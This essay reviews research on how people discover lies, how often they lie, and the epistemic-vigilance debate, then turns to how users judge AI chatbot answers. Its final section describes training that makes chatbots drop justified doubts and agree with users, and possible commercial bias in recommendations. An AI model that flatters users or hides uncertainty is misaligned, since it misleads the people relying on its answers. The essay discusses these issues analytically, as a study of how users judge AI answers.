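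Petrocelli points out that the experiments used trivia and tested only the effect of labels, not of anyone's actual behaviour. The researchers told the students the source's motive, much as Cai and Wang told their receivers, so the students never had to work out for themselves whether a source was lying or indifferent to the truth.

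## How lies are discovered in everyday life

In most lie detection experiments, researchers decide what the judges know and when they have to answer. In 2002, Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and three colleagues instead asked college students to recall a lie that someone had told them. The students answered the question, "how exactly did you find out that the person lied to you?" They also estimated how much time had passed before they knew for sure.

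Junger and colleagues report that 32% of the lies were discovered through a third party, 18% through physical evidence, 8% through an unsolicited confession, and others through a combination of methods. *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies* (Novotny, Carr and Frank, 2018) reports that 11.3% of the students relied at least in part on the liar's behaviour, including wording, and only 2.4% relied on it alone.

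The students recognized 14.9% of the lies immediately, but took more than an hour to discover 80.9%, more than a day to discover 60.3% and more than a week to discover 39.7%. Even if every discovery based on behaviour alone was immediate, these would make up only about a sixth of the immediate discoveries. For the rest, the students must have had other information, such as prior knowledge of the truth.

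These percentages cover only lies that students eventually discovered. Physical evidence exposed 18% of those, but it may expose a much smaller share of all lies, since students couldn't report lies they still believed. The survey also left out honest statements that students had wrongly doubted, so it can't show how accurately they told lies from honest statements.

### Suspicion and proof

Park's question may also have skewed the answers toward hard evidence, because a student who correctly read a friend's face but never got proof might not have felt sure enough to call it a discovery. Novotny and colleagues tested this by asking some students about a lie they had discovered and others about a lie they had suspected. The table shows the answers of 158 students.

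| What the student relied on | Discovered lie | Suspected lie |
|---|---|---|
| Physical evidence | 37% | 19% |
| A third party | 36% | 7% |
| A confession | 15% | 1% |
| A conflict with what the student already knew | 7% | 18% |
| The liar's behaviour | 1% | 43% |
| Several of these | 4% | 11% |

A second study with 142 students found a smaller difference in the same direction. Behaviour made up 14% of the evidence for discovered lies and 38% for suspected ones.

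Novotny and colleagues think that people often detect lies in two stages. For example, a normally relaxed friend blushes when you ask why he missed your party. So you ask someone else where he was and learn that he went to another party.

Novotny et al. (2018) went too far in claiming that people mention behaviour more often than other evidence when they explain why they suspected a lie. Masip and Sánchez (2019) reanalyzed the data in *How People Really Suspect Lies* and found no such difference in the first study, while in the second, people mentioned other evidence more often. Masip and Sánchez did agree that behaviour matters more for suspecting lies than for discovering them.

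It is unclear how often suspicions based on behaviour are right. The students described occasions when they became convinced of a lie, so their accounts leave out the times when a blush meant nothing. Some may have remembered the blush only because they later learned the truth. The friend's blush stands out because he is normally relaxed, but someone meeting a stranger doesn't know what is normal for that person.

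### What police officers believe and what they remember

Masip and Herrero (2015), in *Police Detection of Deception*, asked police officers and members of the public how they thought lies could be detected and how they had discovered a lie themselves. Both groups mostly said that lies could be detected from behaviour, such as demeanour, but that they had discovered lies through evidence, third parties and other contextual information. The officers described one lie from work and one from their private lives, and gave similar answers for both. Of their accounts of lies at work, 95% included evidence other than behaviour and 38% included behaviour.

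So the officers believed in behavioural cues even though their successes had mostly come from something else. Perhaps experience doesn't correct this belief because an officer who finds stolen goods on a nervous suspect can credit the nervousness as well as the search.

The difference might also have come from the questions, since one was general and the other was about a particular lie. Sánchez and Masip tested this in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (2020) with 70 students, mostly in criminology. The students first said how they believed lies could be detected. Then some recalled one lie they had discovered, some recalled several, and others described how they usually discover lies. All three groups mentioned behaviour less and other evidence more than when they had stated their beliefs. About 40% of the students had initially suggested polygraphs or similar equipment,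 but nobody mentioned any when describing how they had actually discovered lies.

Unlike in the earlier studies, behaviour remained the most common answer even for real lies. Among students who described a single lie, 81% mentioned behaviour and 73% mentioned other evidence. Sánchez and Masip suspect that many students listed what had made them suspicious along with what had confirmed the lie. One student became suspicious when a friend was oddly vague about a visit to the doctor, then learned the truth from the friend's sister, who said that the friend was having tests for breast cancer. The friend later admitted to hiding it.

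This study is an exception. When Masip and Sánchez combined the earlier results, 82% of the evidence people cited for how they had discovered lies was non-behavioural and 17% was behavioural.

### A ten-week record of discovered lies

People who are asked to recall one lie probably choose a memorable one. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, reduced this problem by having students fill in a survey each time they felt they had detected a lie. Over ten weeks, 25 students reported 67 lies.

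The students discovered 61% of these lies without having suspected anything. Of the 58 pieces of evidence that exposed the unsuspected lies, 48 were not behavioural. In one of the researchers' examples, a man believes his girlfriend spent the weekend studying until he sees a Facebook photo of her dancing at a party.

Students who suspected a lie before discovering it paid attention to the speaker's behaviour, but this seldom helped them most. Of the 19 strategies they named as most useful, 14 were ways of getting other evidence and four were ways of observing or eliciting behaviour.

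The students noticed 43% of the lies within ten minutes, far more than the 14.9% that Park's students recognized at once. People who report lies promptly may include small ones they would otherwise soon forget, in which case Park's survey exaggerates the usual delay. The samples also differed, and 67 lies is a small number. In both studies, though, people discovered most of the lies later.

Most of the lies came from people the students saw regularly, such as friends, parents and classmates. Only four of the 67 came from distant acquaintances, a category that included strangers. The study also covered only lies told face to face, so it provides little evidence about anonymous messages. The ways the students discovered lies may not work for an anonymous text, because the recipient has no mutual friends to ask, whereas a student whose classmate lied about Saturday night might meet someone who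 was there.

### How often people lie

Most lies probably go unnoticed. On average, each student discovered about one lie every four weeks, counting four students who signed up but found none. Estimating how many lies they missed requires knowing how often people lie.

In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults in an online survey how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The survey defined a lie as any intentional attempt, large or small, to mislead someone. Respondents counted lies to family, friends, business contacts, acquaintances and strangers, both face to face and by other means.

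The average was 1.65 lies, but 59.9% of people reported none. Half of all the lies came from 5.3% of the people, and 22.7% came from just 1%. Among those who had lied, the numbers roughly followed a power law:

number of people who told x lies ≈ 152 ÷ x^1.2

According to this formula, about 152 people told one lie, 66 told two and 29 told four.

Every lie has at least one hearer, so people on average hear at least as many lies as they tell. At 1.65 lies a day, a person would hear about 46 in four weeks, whereas Sánchez's students discovered one in that time. The comparison is rough, because it combines American adults with Spanish students and includes polite lies that few hearers would bother to report. Still, the lies discovered in these studies are probably a small and unusual fraction of the total.

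Other surveys have also found that a few people tell a large share of the lies. In *A few prolific liars in Japan*, 37.4% of participants had told no lies in the past day, while 11.1% had told 59.3% of the total. In *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, 39% had told none, and six people had told 38.5% of the lies.

One day's answers can't distinguish a habitual liar from someone who lied unusually often that day. A later study described by HealthDay (2021) therefore followed 632 people for 91 days. About three quarters of them consistently told few lies. Stable differences between people explained about 58% of the variation in lying, and changes from day to day explained the rest. Levine told HealthDay that the top 1% told more than 15 lies a day, "day in, day out".

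All these figures depend on people reporting their lies accurately. Some may forget small lies or be too ashamed to report larger ones, and a few may exaggerate. One participant in Japan reported 150 lies in a day, about a sixth of the survey's total. The distribution kept its shape, though, when the researchers left out everyone who had little confidence in their own count. Serota and Levine (2014) cite research in which self-reports agreed with other measures of lying. But in *From vulnerability to duplicity*, the number of big lies people admitted to correlated only weakly (.149) with cheating on a word puzzle. Cheating on one puzzle is a crude measure of how often someone lies, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that the reports were wrong.

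### Is it sensible to believe strangers?

In the 91-day study, lies made up about 7% of participants' communication, and nearly 90% of them were white lies. If 7% of what strangers say were also false, someone who believed all of it would be right 93% of the time. If participants reported only half of their lies, the figure would still be 86%.

Levine therefore argues that presuming honesty usually gives people correct beliefs, although they are occasionally deceived. If 7% of statements are lies, believing everyone does more good than harm on average as long as believing a lie harms the hearer less than about 13 times as much as believing a true statement helps (0.93 ÷ 0.07). Asking a passer-by for directions easily meets this condition because a wrong answer wastes only a few minutes, but sending one's savings to a caller who promises a high return does not.

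Because a few people tell most of the lies, the average rate of lying is also a poor guide to unsolicited messages. Suppose that 99 out of 100 people each send one honest text a year to someone they don't know, while the hundredth sends 1,000 fraudulent ones. Only 1% of the senders are dishonest, but about 91% of the texts are fraudulent. It is therefore safer to trust a stranger one has chosen to approach, like the passer-by, than a stranger who makes contact first.

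*Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews* recommends working out how common lies are in each setting. An investigator with years of case files might manage this, but someone who gets one odd text can only guess.

### Discovering a stranger's lies

Fraud surveys give a better picture of lies by strangers than students' recollections do. In the Dutch survey by Junger and colleagues, most people who saw through an attempted fraud credited their knowledge of fraud. Only 5.5% had contacted other people, 4% had searched online and 2.2% had contacted their bank or credit card company.

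People who named knowledge of fraud as a way to avoid it were less likely to be victims, whereas those who named any other strategy, including looking for information, were more likely to be. People who had avoided a fraud explained what had worked, while victims explained what might have saved them, most often looking for information. Much of the link between looking for information and being a victim may therefore reflect victims wishing they had checked, so it doesn't show that checking is harmful.

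The near victims could respond quickly because they had evidence of the scheme before the fraudster contacted them. Once a bank finds out that criminals are posing as its help desk, it can warn its customers, who may then recognize the next call immediately. But someone must first discover the lies, often after losing money, so the first people to encounter a new kind of fraud have no warning.

Waiting can help them, but, as with the quarantine texts, it may reveal only that a claim was false, not whether the writer lied.

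## The theory of epistemic vigilance and the dispute over it

People are barely better than chance at spotting a stranger's lie as they hear it, and they discover many lies late or never, yet they still listen to each other. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and six co-authors tried to explain why in *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010). They proposed that people have a set of mental mechanisms that assess what others tell them and so limit the risk of misinformation. They offered this as a starting point for research and described several of their assumptions as rather speculative. The critics discussed here agree that people are somewhat vigilant, but doubt that this protects them much.

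### From understanding to belief

Suppose Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy, who thinks of Joan as an underpaid junior academic, objects that champagne is expensive. Barbara replies, "Joan has money." Andy already believes that Joan has some money, so there would be no point in telling him only that. He therefore takes Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne. He finds this meaning by looking for something that would be worth hearing if it were true.

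Sperber and colleagues call this a "stance of trust" and think hearers have to adopt it to understand what anyone says. The stance is tentative because Andy has only interpreted Barbara's words as if he were going to accept them. He can still conclude that she is wrong about Joan.

Barbara's reply also prompts Andy to assess whether to believe her, which he can do while still interpreting it. If the assessment turns up a reason for doubt, he may hesitate or disbelieve her. Otherwise he accepts what she said. Understanding therefore requires only provisional trust, not the momentary belief that Gilbert's theory proposes, although this trust may make people more likely to accept what they are told.

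Sperber and colleagues also reject the view that people trust by default and start checking only when something looks wrong, because someone who is paying no attention won't notice the problem. They compare conversation to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they keep track of where others are heading, mostly unconsciously, and watch more closely when someone seems absent-minded or aggressive.

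### What a hearer can assess

A reliable source has to be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it with this audience. Someone who doesn't care whether her statements are true lacks benevolence in this sense, even if she means no harm. Both qualities depend on the circumstances. For example, you might trust Joan on Japanese prints, but trust her less when she is selling one.

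Working this out for every speaker and topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which people judged the trustworthiness of faces in photographs. Judgments made after a tenth of a second correlated .73 with judgments made without a time limit. The correlation suggests that people form such impressions very fast, but it doesn't measure whether the impressions are accurate.

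Hearers can also assess what the source says. A few statements refute themselves, such as "I am mute" said aloud, but hearers usually have to compare a statement with what they already believe. Nobody can search their whole memory each time, so Sperber and colleagues propose that hearers check the statement against the related beliefs that come to mind as they understand it.

For example, you might believe that Gil is a doctor when Lucy tells you that he is only 22. Since it takes many years to become a doctor, you can't easily accept both. If you don't consider Lucy a reliable source, you will ignore her. If you were never sure about Gil's job, you will change your mind about that. If you trust Lucy and are also confident that Gil is a doctor, you will have to stop and think.

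A speaker who expects to be doubted can offer an argument. When Andy remarks that their friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, Barbara suspects that Steve does have one but that Andy won't take her word for it. So she says that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy can then infer for himself that Steve may have a girlfriend, without relying on Barbara's opinion, though he still has to trust her about the visits unless he has noticed them too.

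Sperber and his co-author Hugo Mercier think that reasoning mainly helps speakers persuade wary listeners and helps listeners evaluate arguments. This would explain why people tend to look for reasons that support their own side, which would be a strange habit if reasoning were mainly for finding the truth on one's own.

### One message from an unknown number

Suppose that someone receives the quarantine text from an unknown number and has never heard of the Stafford Act.

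| What the recipient could assess | What there is to go on |
|---|---|
| The source's competence | The text's own claim that an official met with the president |
| The source's benevolence | Nothing |
| Fit with existing beliefs | News about the epidemic |
| Arguments | Almost nothing, since the text mostly reports what somebody heard |

The recipient can easily understand the text and see why it would matter if it were true. Assessing the source is much harder, because the only evidence that the writer is a well-informed official is the text itself. The recipient can't see the writer's face, has no track record to recall, and can't tell what the writer stands to gain.

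Only the content is left to check. The beliefs that come to mind will mostly be about a spreading disease and a government taking unusual measures, and the text fits them well. A recipient who knew what the Stafford Act does could object if that knowledge came to mind while reading.

So the assessment may turn up no reason for doubt, and the recipient will tend to believe the text. In Sperber and colleagues' account, a hearer who knows the source well will also tend to believe a statement that passes every test. The account doesn't distinguish between finding nothing wrong and having nothing to check. Some people treat the lack of information as a reason for doubt, as Pamela Chelin did when she noticed that the sources in her message were unnamed. The theory allows for this but doesn't predict who will do it or when.

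Someone who gets the text from a friend can assess the friend, but even an honest and sensible friend may have poor reasons for believing it. Sperber and colleagues point out that even if everyone in a chain has good reasons to trust the previous person, confidence in the original source should fall as the chain gets longer. If each person has a 90% chance of being right to trust the previous one, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is about 59% after five links (0.9⁵) and 12% after twenty. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people's vigilance is mainly directed at face-to-face conversation, where such problems are easier to notice, and is "short-sighted" about information that spreads through a whole population.

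Reputation is often the only other thing a hearer can use to judge an unfamiliar source. But people often repeat that someone is trustworthy only because they have heard it from others, so a reputation may be based on little direct experience of the source.

### Do people believe too much or too little?

Mercier has taken the theory further. *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) reviewed evidence from psychology and social science and argued that people are not strongly gullible. Mercier now calls the mechanisms "open vigilance" because they have to let in useful messages as well as keep out harmful ones. In Mercier's view, people more often go wrong by rejecting true messages, such as those about climate change or vaccines, than by accepting false ones. One reason, according to *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), is that these mechanisms lead people to reject messages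 that clash with what they already believe.

Some of the evidence comes from the experiments in which people gave advice too little weight. Mercier also points to the poor record of mass persuasion. Flyers and automated phone calls, for instance, have almost no net effect on American presidential elections.

In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, Mercier cites dozens, perhaps hundreds, of experiments in which people given a good argument or information from an authority they trusted nearly always changed their minds in the expected direction, though often only slightly.

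The failure of persuasion campaigns is weak evidence about how people respond to messages from strangers. Campaigns usually aim to change views that people already hold, but recipients of a stranger's message may have no view on what it claims, such as whether someone they don't know attended a meeting.

Research on news provides larger and more direct evidence. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles. In these studies, 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news items and items that fact-checkers had found to be false. On average, they rated the true items 1.12 standard deviations more accurate. Bond and DePaulo's figure for judgments of lies and truths was about 0.40, though the two measures are only roughly comparable.

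Pfänder and Altay also compared two kinds of error, rating true items too low and rating false ones too high. If people on average rate true items 0.6 and false ones 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, they rate the true ones 0.4 too low and the false ones 0.3 too high, so they are slightly too sceptical. Across the studies, people erred toward scepticism by 0.32 standard deviations. This supports Mercier, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the answer scale. It was 0.51 on a four-point scale, about 0.22 when people answered yes or no, and practically zero on a seven-point scale.

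People are much better at judging news than at judging strangers' lies, perhaps because false news tends to be more surprising and sensational than true news, and because people usually know something about the subject. The false items were also ones that fact-checkers had chosen to examine, and these may be easier to recognize than the average falsehood. How well people told true items from false ones did not differ significantly between studies that showed where the news came from and studies that didn't, so people may have relied mainly on the content. But those studies may also have differed in other ways.

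These results suggest that people can often tell when a public claim is false, but they don't show that people can tell when a source is lying. They also offer little help with a claim that is unsurprising and about something the hearer knows nothing about.

Mercier was once deceived by such a claim. A respectable-looking man on the street said he was a doctor, had lost his wallet, and urgently needed twenty euros for a taxi. He gave Mercier a business card with a number to call for repayment. Mercier paid, and later found that neither the doctor nor his secretary existed. The story was plausible, but all the evidence for it came from the man asking for the money.

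Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's later work agrees that people are less gullible than many scholars have thought, but does not accept that their vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful. The main argument that vigilance must work fairly well is evolutionary.

### The evolutionary argument

Sperber and colleagues do not set out their argument formally, but one can reconstruct it as follows:

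1. Communication takes effort on both sides, so it will persist only if both speakers and hearers gain from it on average.
2. Hearers gain by learning things that are true and relevant.
3. Speakers gain by influencing what hearers think or do, and a false statement sometimes achieves this better than a true one.
4. Speakers therefore often stand to gain by deceiving.
5. If hearers could not adjust their trust, speakers would exploit them until listening did more harm than good, and hearers would stop listening.
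6. People have not stopped listening.
7. So hearers must be able to adjust their trust well enough to gain from communication on average.

Step 5 of the argument assumes that only the hearer's vigilance would deter speakers from lying. The argument does not require hearers to catch most lies.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian challenged this assumption in 2013 in *The Evolution of Testimony*, which distinguishes two versions of the argument. In the stronger version, communication would collapse without vigilance, which would be true only if speakers were dishonest very often. In the weaker version, hearers would still gain from believing everything, but would gain more by filtering out some lies. This version can be true even if lies are fairly rare, but only if the benefits of vigilance outweigh its drawbacks.

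With the figures from earlier research, one can estimate when that would be so. Suppose that 7% of statements are lies, as in the 91-day study, and that a hearer disbelieves 47% of lies and 39% of truths, like the average laboratory judge. Compared with someone who believes everything, this hearer rejects about 3.3 lies in every 100 statements but also about 36 truths:

advantage = (3.3 × harm from believing a lie) − (36.3 × benefit from believing a truth)

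Using this degree of skill serves the hearer better than believing everyone only if a lie does more than about 11 times as much harm as a truth does good. If a lie does more than about 15 times as much, believing nobody would be better. So the skill is worth using only in a narrow range of situations, even before counting the effort.

Judges in laboratory studies know that some of the statements are lies, so people probably disbelieve far less than 39% of what they hear in daily life. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to how vigilance works in ordinary conversation, but it shows why catching some lies isn't enough to make a hearer better off.

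### Looking out for lies and catching them

Michaelian's central distinction is between "bare" vigilance, which is looking out for deception, and "effective" vigilance, which is catching it. Much of the evidence for epistemic vigilance concerns bare vigilance, but the evolutionary argument depends on effective vigilance, because a hearer who looks for lies but can't find them gains nothing from looking.

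The experiment with faces is good evidence that people look for signs of trustworthiness, but not that they find any. Michaelian notes that people tend to trust baby-faced strangers more, although there seems to be no reason to expect such strangers to be more honest.

Because people detect lies with only about 54% accuracy, Michaelian concludes that vigilance is "weakly effective". By this he means that people are vigilant and usually avoid deception, but their vigilance is not the main reason they avoid it.

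Even this small success may not require people to be constantly on guard. Michaelian adopts a suggestion by Levine that most people lie without giving themselves away, while a few lie so badly that almost everyone notices. Suppose students average 55 on a test of 100 true-or-false questions. They might each know about 10 answers and guess the other 90. Or 10 of the questions might be so easy that everyone gets them right, and the rest so hard that everyone has to guess. The second explanation fits better if the students' scores hardly differ, as is true of lie-detection scores.

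A few bad liars would be enough to explain Bond and DePaulo's averages, in which judges disbelieved 39% of truths and 47% of lies. If about 13% of lies were obvious and always caught, and judges disbelieved the rest exactly as often as truths, they would catch 47% of lies overall.

On this account, a hearer paying ordinary attention to a conversation will notice if the speaker suddenly becomes extremely nervous, and can then consider deliberately whether the speaker is lying. Michaelian thinks people usually get the right answer in such cases. He has little direct evidence for this, and honest people can be nervous too.

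Michaelian argues that most statements are true, even if hearers catch few lies, because lying burdens the speaker. Liars risk their reputation, and most people have learned to feel bad about lying. He puts the most weight on the mental effort. A liar has to invent a coherent story, hold back the truth, which comes to mind automatically, and monitor the listener's reactions. An honest speaker can mostly just report what happened.

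Similar cases occur among animals. Some sparrows have patches of plumage that indicate how well they fight. A weak bird could easily grow such a patch, but the patches are still reliable. One possible explanation is that cheats suffer for their false signals. This can keep signals reliable if others can check them fairly easily and if a cheat is worse off when caught. Michaelian thinks human speech often meets both conditions, since people can often discover lies later.

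Constant monitoring would take up attention, and a hearer who questions everyone closely will offend people. Michaelian therefore thinks it makes sense to believe people by default and to become vigilant only when something prompts it. In an earlier paper, *(Social) Metacognition and (Self-)Trust*, Michaelian (2012) argued that monitoring oneself is fundamental to the reliability of memory, but that monitoring other people does little to make testimony reliable.

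The 54% figure is strong evidence against effective vigilance toward strangers whom the hearer knows nothing about, but weaker evidence against the theory as a whole. Sperber and colleagues accepted that people are poor at detecting lies from behaviour, and were more interested in how people adjust their trust to the speaker, the topic and the situation. The judges who learned about the speakers' incentives, or about the facts of a case, adjusted their trust very well. But Michaelian cites the psychologist Aldert Vrij's point that people don't seem to be better at detecting lies by those close to them, whom they know a lot about.

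### Studies of children's trust

Some of the most important evidence for epistemic vigilance comes from children. By the age of two, they often correct statements they think are false. By four, they can predict that a dishonest informant will give them false information. Sperber and colleagues take these findings as evidence against the common belief that young children are simply gullible.

Michaelian examined what the children in these experiments knew about their informants. In a 2009 study by Olivier Mascaro and Sperber, experimenters told three-year-olds that one puppet was kind and another mean, and the children tended to believe the kind one. In a second experiment, children were told that a puppet was a "big liar" who always told lies. The three-year-olds tended to believe it anyway, while children aged four and older worked out that the opposite of what it said was true. In a third,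 children heard that a mean puppet did not want them to find a sweet, and the older ones were better at predicting that the puppet would mislead them about where it was.

Fabrice Clément and colleagues studied competence in 2004. Experimenters told children that one puppet always gave the right answer and that another gave strange answers, and the children could also see this for themselves. The four- and five-year-olds tended to prefer what the reliable puppet said, but they tended to trust what they had seen over even the reliable puppet.

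In all these experiments, the children either heard in advance how trustworthy the source was or had a chance to find out. A child who distrusts a puppet after hearing that it is a liar is in much the same position as an adult who knows that a caller is a convicted fraudster. The experiments show that children can use information about a source's trustworthiness and get better at it with age, but they do not test whether a child can recognize a dishonest stranger without that information.

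Clément acknowledged in 2010 that relatively little research had studied children who know nothing about the speaker's reliability or the truth of the statement. He pointed to evidence that they consider the speaker's age, whether the speaker is familiar and whether other people agree. Michaelian replies that this shows what children pay attention to but not how often they are right. Children also seem to rely on whether a speaker looks away, which is a poor guide to deception.

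### Are speakers honest because hearers are vigilant?

Sperber replied to Michaelian the same year in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), which maintains that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant. The 2010 paper had already suggested that people are honest partly because dishonesty benefits them less often when audiences are vigilant.

If this is right, we can't measure the value of vigilance by counting the lies that people catch. If a train company's inspectors rarely catch anyone without a ticket, they may be useless, or they may be so effective that almost everyone buys a ticket. For the same reason, the low rate of lying in everyday life fits both Sperber's view and Michaelian's.

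But ticket inspectors who could not tell a valid ticket from a forgery would deter very few people. Similarly, hearers who judge strangers' statements at close to chance can't deter much deception through their immediate judgments. More plausibly, speakers fear that hearers might discover the deception later and remember it.

The two views differ here partly over what counts as vigilance. Michaelian considers only the detection of deception in real time, and treats later discovery as ordinary sensitivity to evidence. Sperber and colleagues include keeping track of who has been reliable in source vigilance. If a person stops trusting a friend after discovering that the friend lied, and the friend's other acquaintances hear about it, Michaelian would count this as a social penalty for lying, while Sperber and colleagues could count it as vigilance.

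Sperber's and Michaelian's views still differ on what would happen if hearers could neither check statements nor hold anything against the speaker. Sperber's view implies that lying would become much more common, while Michaelian's implies that much of the honesty would remain because lying would still take effort and feel wrong.

Gneezy's game comes close to this situation. Receivers could not see the payoffs, so senders could lie with little fear of discovery. Even so, about two thirds of the messages were true, which supports Michaelian's claim that people have their own reasons to be honest. But about a third were lies, far more than the roughly 7% of everyday communication that people report as lies. This difference fits the idea that hearers normally deter speakers from lying. The comparison is rough, because every sender in the game had a reason to lie, while people in everyday conversation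 mostly don't.

A better test would have the same people send messages over many rounds, with receivers who could check the messages later in some groups but not in others. If honesty declined steadily only in the groups that could not check, this would support Sperber. But a group that stayed honest might be following habits learned from a lifetime of dealing with vigilant people. Researchers could not rule this out, because everyone has grown up with that experience.

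Both explanations of honesty offer less reassurance than usual to someone who gets a message from an unknown number. The recipient can't remember the sender as a liar or warn mutual friends, so neither vigilance nor reputation gives the sender much reason to be honest. Conscience might, but a practised fraudster is presumably used to ignoring it. Sending the same text to a thousand people also takes hardly more mental effort than sending it to one. Michaelian himself notes that a strong truth bias may have suited people in small groups, who could easily discover lies afterwards, but may no longer suit people who have many one-time dealings with strangers.

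### Vigilance about status

The philosopher Joseph Shieber accepts that people are vigilant but denies that they are mainly vigilant about truth. In *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, he argues that defenders of the theory think vigilance has a purpose and assume, without good reason, that this purpose must be to track the truth.

He adds that people are poor judges of competence as well as honesty. In a study by Antonakis and Dalgas, adults judged from photographs which unfamiliar political candidates seemed competent. Their choices matched the election results more than 70% of the time, and so did children's. Shieber infers that voters are swayed by superficial facial features, which reveal little about competence.

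Shieber argues that because vigilance takes effort, it would not have evolved to detect honesty and competence if it detects them so poorly. He suggests that people mainly monitor each other's social status. Other social animals do this without language, and monkeys will give up rewards to look at pictures of higher-ranking monkeys. He also thinks status explains some features of conversation better than the exchange of information does. For example, if people talked mainly to learn things, they should be keener to listen than to speak.

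Research on news partly supports this view but also suggests that it goes too far. Pfänder and Altay found that people were much more sceptical of news that favoured the other political side than of news that favoured their own, so group loyalty does affect what they accept. But people could still tell true news from false, and they did so about equally well in both cases.

It is also possible that vigilance did evolve to track honesty and competence among people who knew each other's records, and that it works badly on photographs and brief recordings of strangers because these contain little useful information.

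### Must a hearer have reasons to trust a stranger?

Philosophers disagree about when it is reasonable to believe testimony. Reductionists such as Elizabeth Fricker think that a hearer needs positive reasons to trust the speaker, and Fricker requires hearers to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness. Anti-reductionists think that people may believe what others tell them by default. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid held that God gave people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe others. More recently, Tyler Burge has argued that a hearer may accept an intelligible statement "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so".

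Jennifer Lackey devised a thought experiment to challenge the view that we may believe testimony by default. Sam is walking in a forest when he sees an alien drop a book. It seems to be a diary in English, and it describes how tigers ate some of the alien's companions on Earth. The diary is sincere and accurate, and Sam has no reason to doubt it. But he has no idea whether aliens tend to be honest, whether they write fiction in the form of diaries, or whether their words mean what ours do. Lackey concludes that it would be unreasonable for him to believe the diary. If she is right, having no reason to doubt testimony is not enough to justify believing it.

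People may be unable to meet Fricker's requirement. Michaelian's *In defence of gullibility* (2010) uses lie-detection research to argue that monitoring speakers produces beliefs no more reliable than blind trust does. When 10% of statements are lies, an average judge's beliefs are only about one percentage point more reliable than those of someone who believes everything. Shieber also uses psychological research to argue that reasonable belief can't depend on monitoring that people do so badly.

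This objection applies to monitoring a speaker's behaviour, but a hearer can have other reasons for trust. Someone who asks a passer-by for directions knows that people in that position have little to gain by lying. Sam has no such knowledge about aliens. The recipient of an anonymous text is somewhere in between, since the writer is probably human but chose to make contact for reasons the recipient doesn't know. On Lackey's view, the recipient would need some further reason to believe the text, while on Burge's they would need only to have no good reason to doubt it.

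## What users of AI systems know about the source and how often they check it

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and about four in ten use them to look for information, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a report based on a February survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Six in ten read the AI-written summaries that search engines put above their results. Both tools rely on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to write answers to almost any question. Someone who asks one about a medicine's side effects may know little more about the source of the answer than about the writer of an anonymous text.

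A chatbot's wrong answer isn't necessarily deceptive, and users can rarely tell whether it is. Most research on how people check chatbot answers therefore covers false statements of any kind.

### An AI system compared with a human stranger

| What a hearer can use | A human stranger | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Face and voice | Available in person, but of little help | None in a typed chat |
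| Wording | Sometimes reveals ignorance or carelessness | Fluent on almost any subject, right or wrong |
| Motive | Personal and often unknown | No ordinary personal motive, but training and business interests may shape answers |
| Record | Usually unknown | Millions of people can observe it, but it varies by topic and version |
| Questions | May cause offence or get no reply | No social cost |
| Other sources | Often have to wait until after the conversation | Usually available at once |

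The missing face and voice matter little, because people who read transcripts detect lies about as well as people who watch the speaker. Fluent wording may matter more, because a stranger's mistakes sometimes give a fraud away, as some near victims in the Dutch survey reported. People also tend to take clear, technical prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject, but a language model can write such prose about things it gets wrong.

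Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that Mercier's case that people are hard to fool is weaker for AI answers. Human speakers who sound sure of themselves put their reputation at risk, so their confidence is some evidence that they are right. A model has no reputation at stake in a particular answer. The answer also draws on more texts than the model can name, so users often can't trace a claim to whoever first made it. Users exercising source vigilance then have little to judge except the answer's style. Kubsch suggests that they imagine an author from that style and judge that author instead.

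A developer has a reputation to protect, since customers may leave if its system often misleads them. This gives the developer a reason to improve answers on average, but a user can infer little from it about any one answer. Kubsch compares AI with people whose identity and record a hearer can find out, but someone who texts from an unknown number has no reputation at stake either.

*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* describes how people who see human sources as biased or unreliable may turn to AI systems that seem more neutral or competent.

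Users of AI systems also have some advantages. They can question a chatbot's claim repeatedly without embarrassment, while a stranger may resent being asked for proof. They can also search for the claim elsewhere or ask a second system, although two systems trained on similar texts may make the same mistake.

### Incentives that users may not see

Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers. A program called a reward model learns to predict these ratings and guides the training. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, cite a study in which reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with added expressions of certainty, and gave hedged statements negative scores. Training on such scores would teach a chatbot to leave out even justified doubts.

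Training can also make a model too agreeable. Kubsch cites 2025 research by Rathje and colleagues, who found that people preferred and trusted agreeable models more, and that brief conversations with them hardened people's views. If people's ratings reflect this preference, training on them will favour agreement whether or not the user is right.

An agreeable model is biased, like the adviser who always says "good", but the direction of its bias depends on the user's opinion. An answer that contradicts the user is therefore better evidence than one that agrees. A user can partly test for this bias by asking the same question in two separate conversations and expressing opposite opinions.

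This test would miss a commercial bias. If a developer earned money whenever users bought a certain brand, its system might recommend that brand to everyone, and both conversations would include the same recommendation. Someone who compared thousands of recommendations with independent product tests might find the pattern, but a user who sees one recommendation can't. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about six in ten people were not confident that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, but such general distrust doesn't help people identify which answers to doubt.

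### How often the answers are wrong

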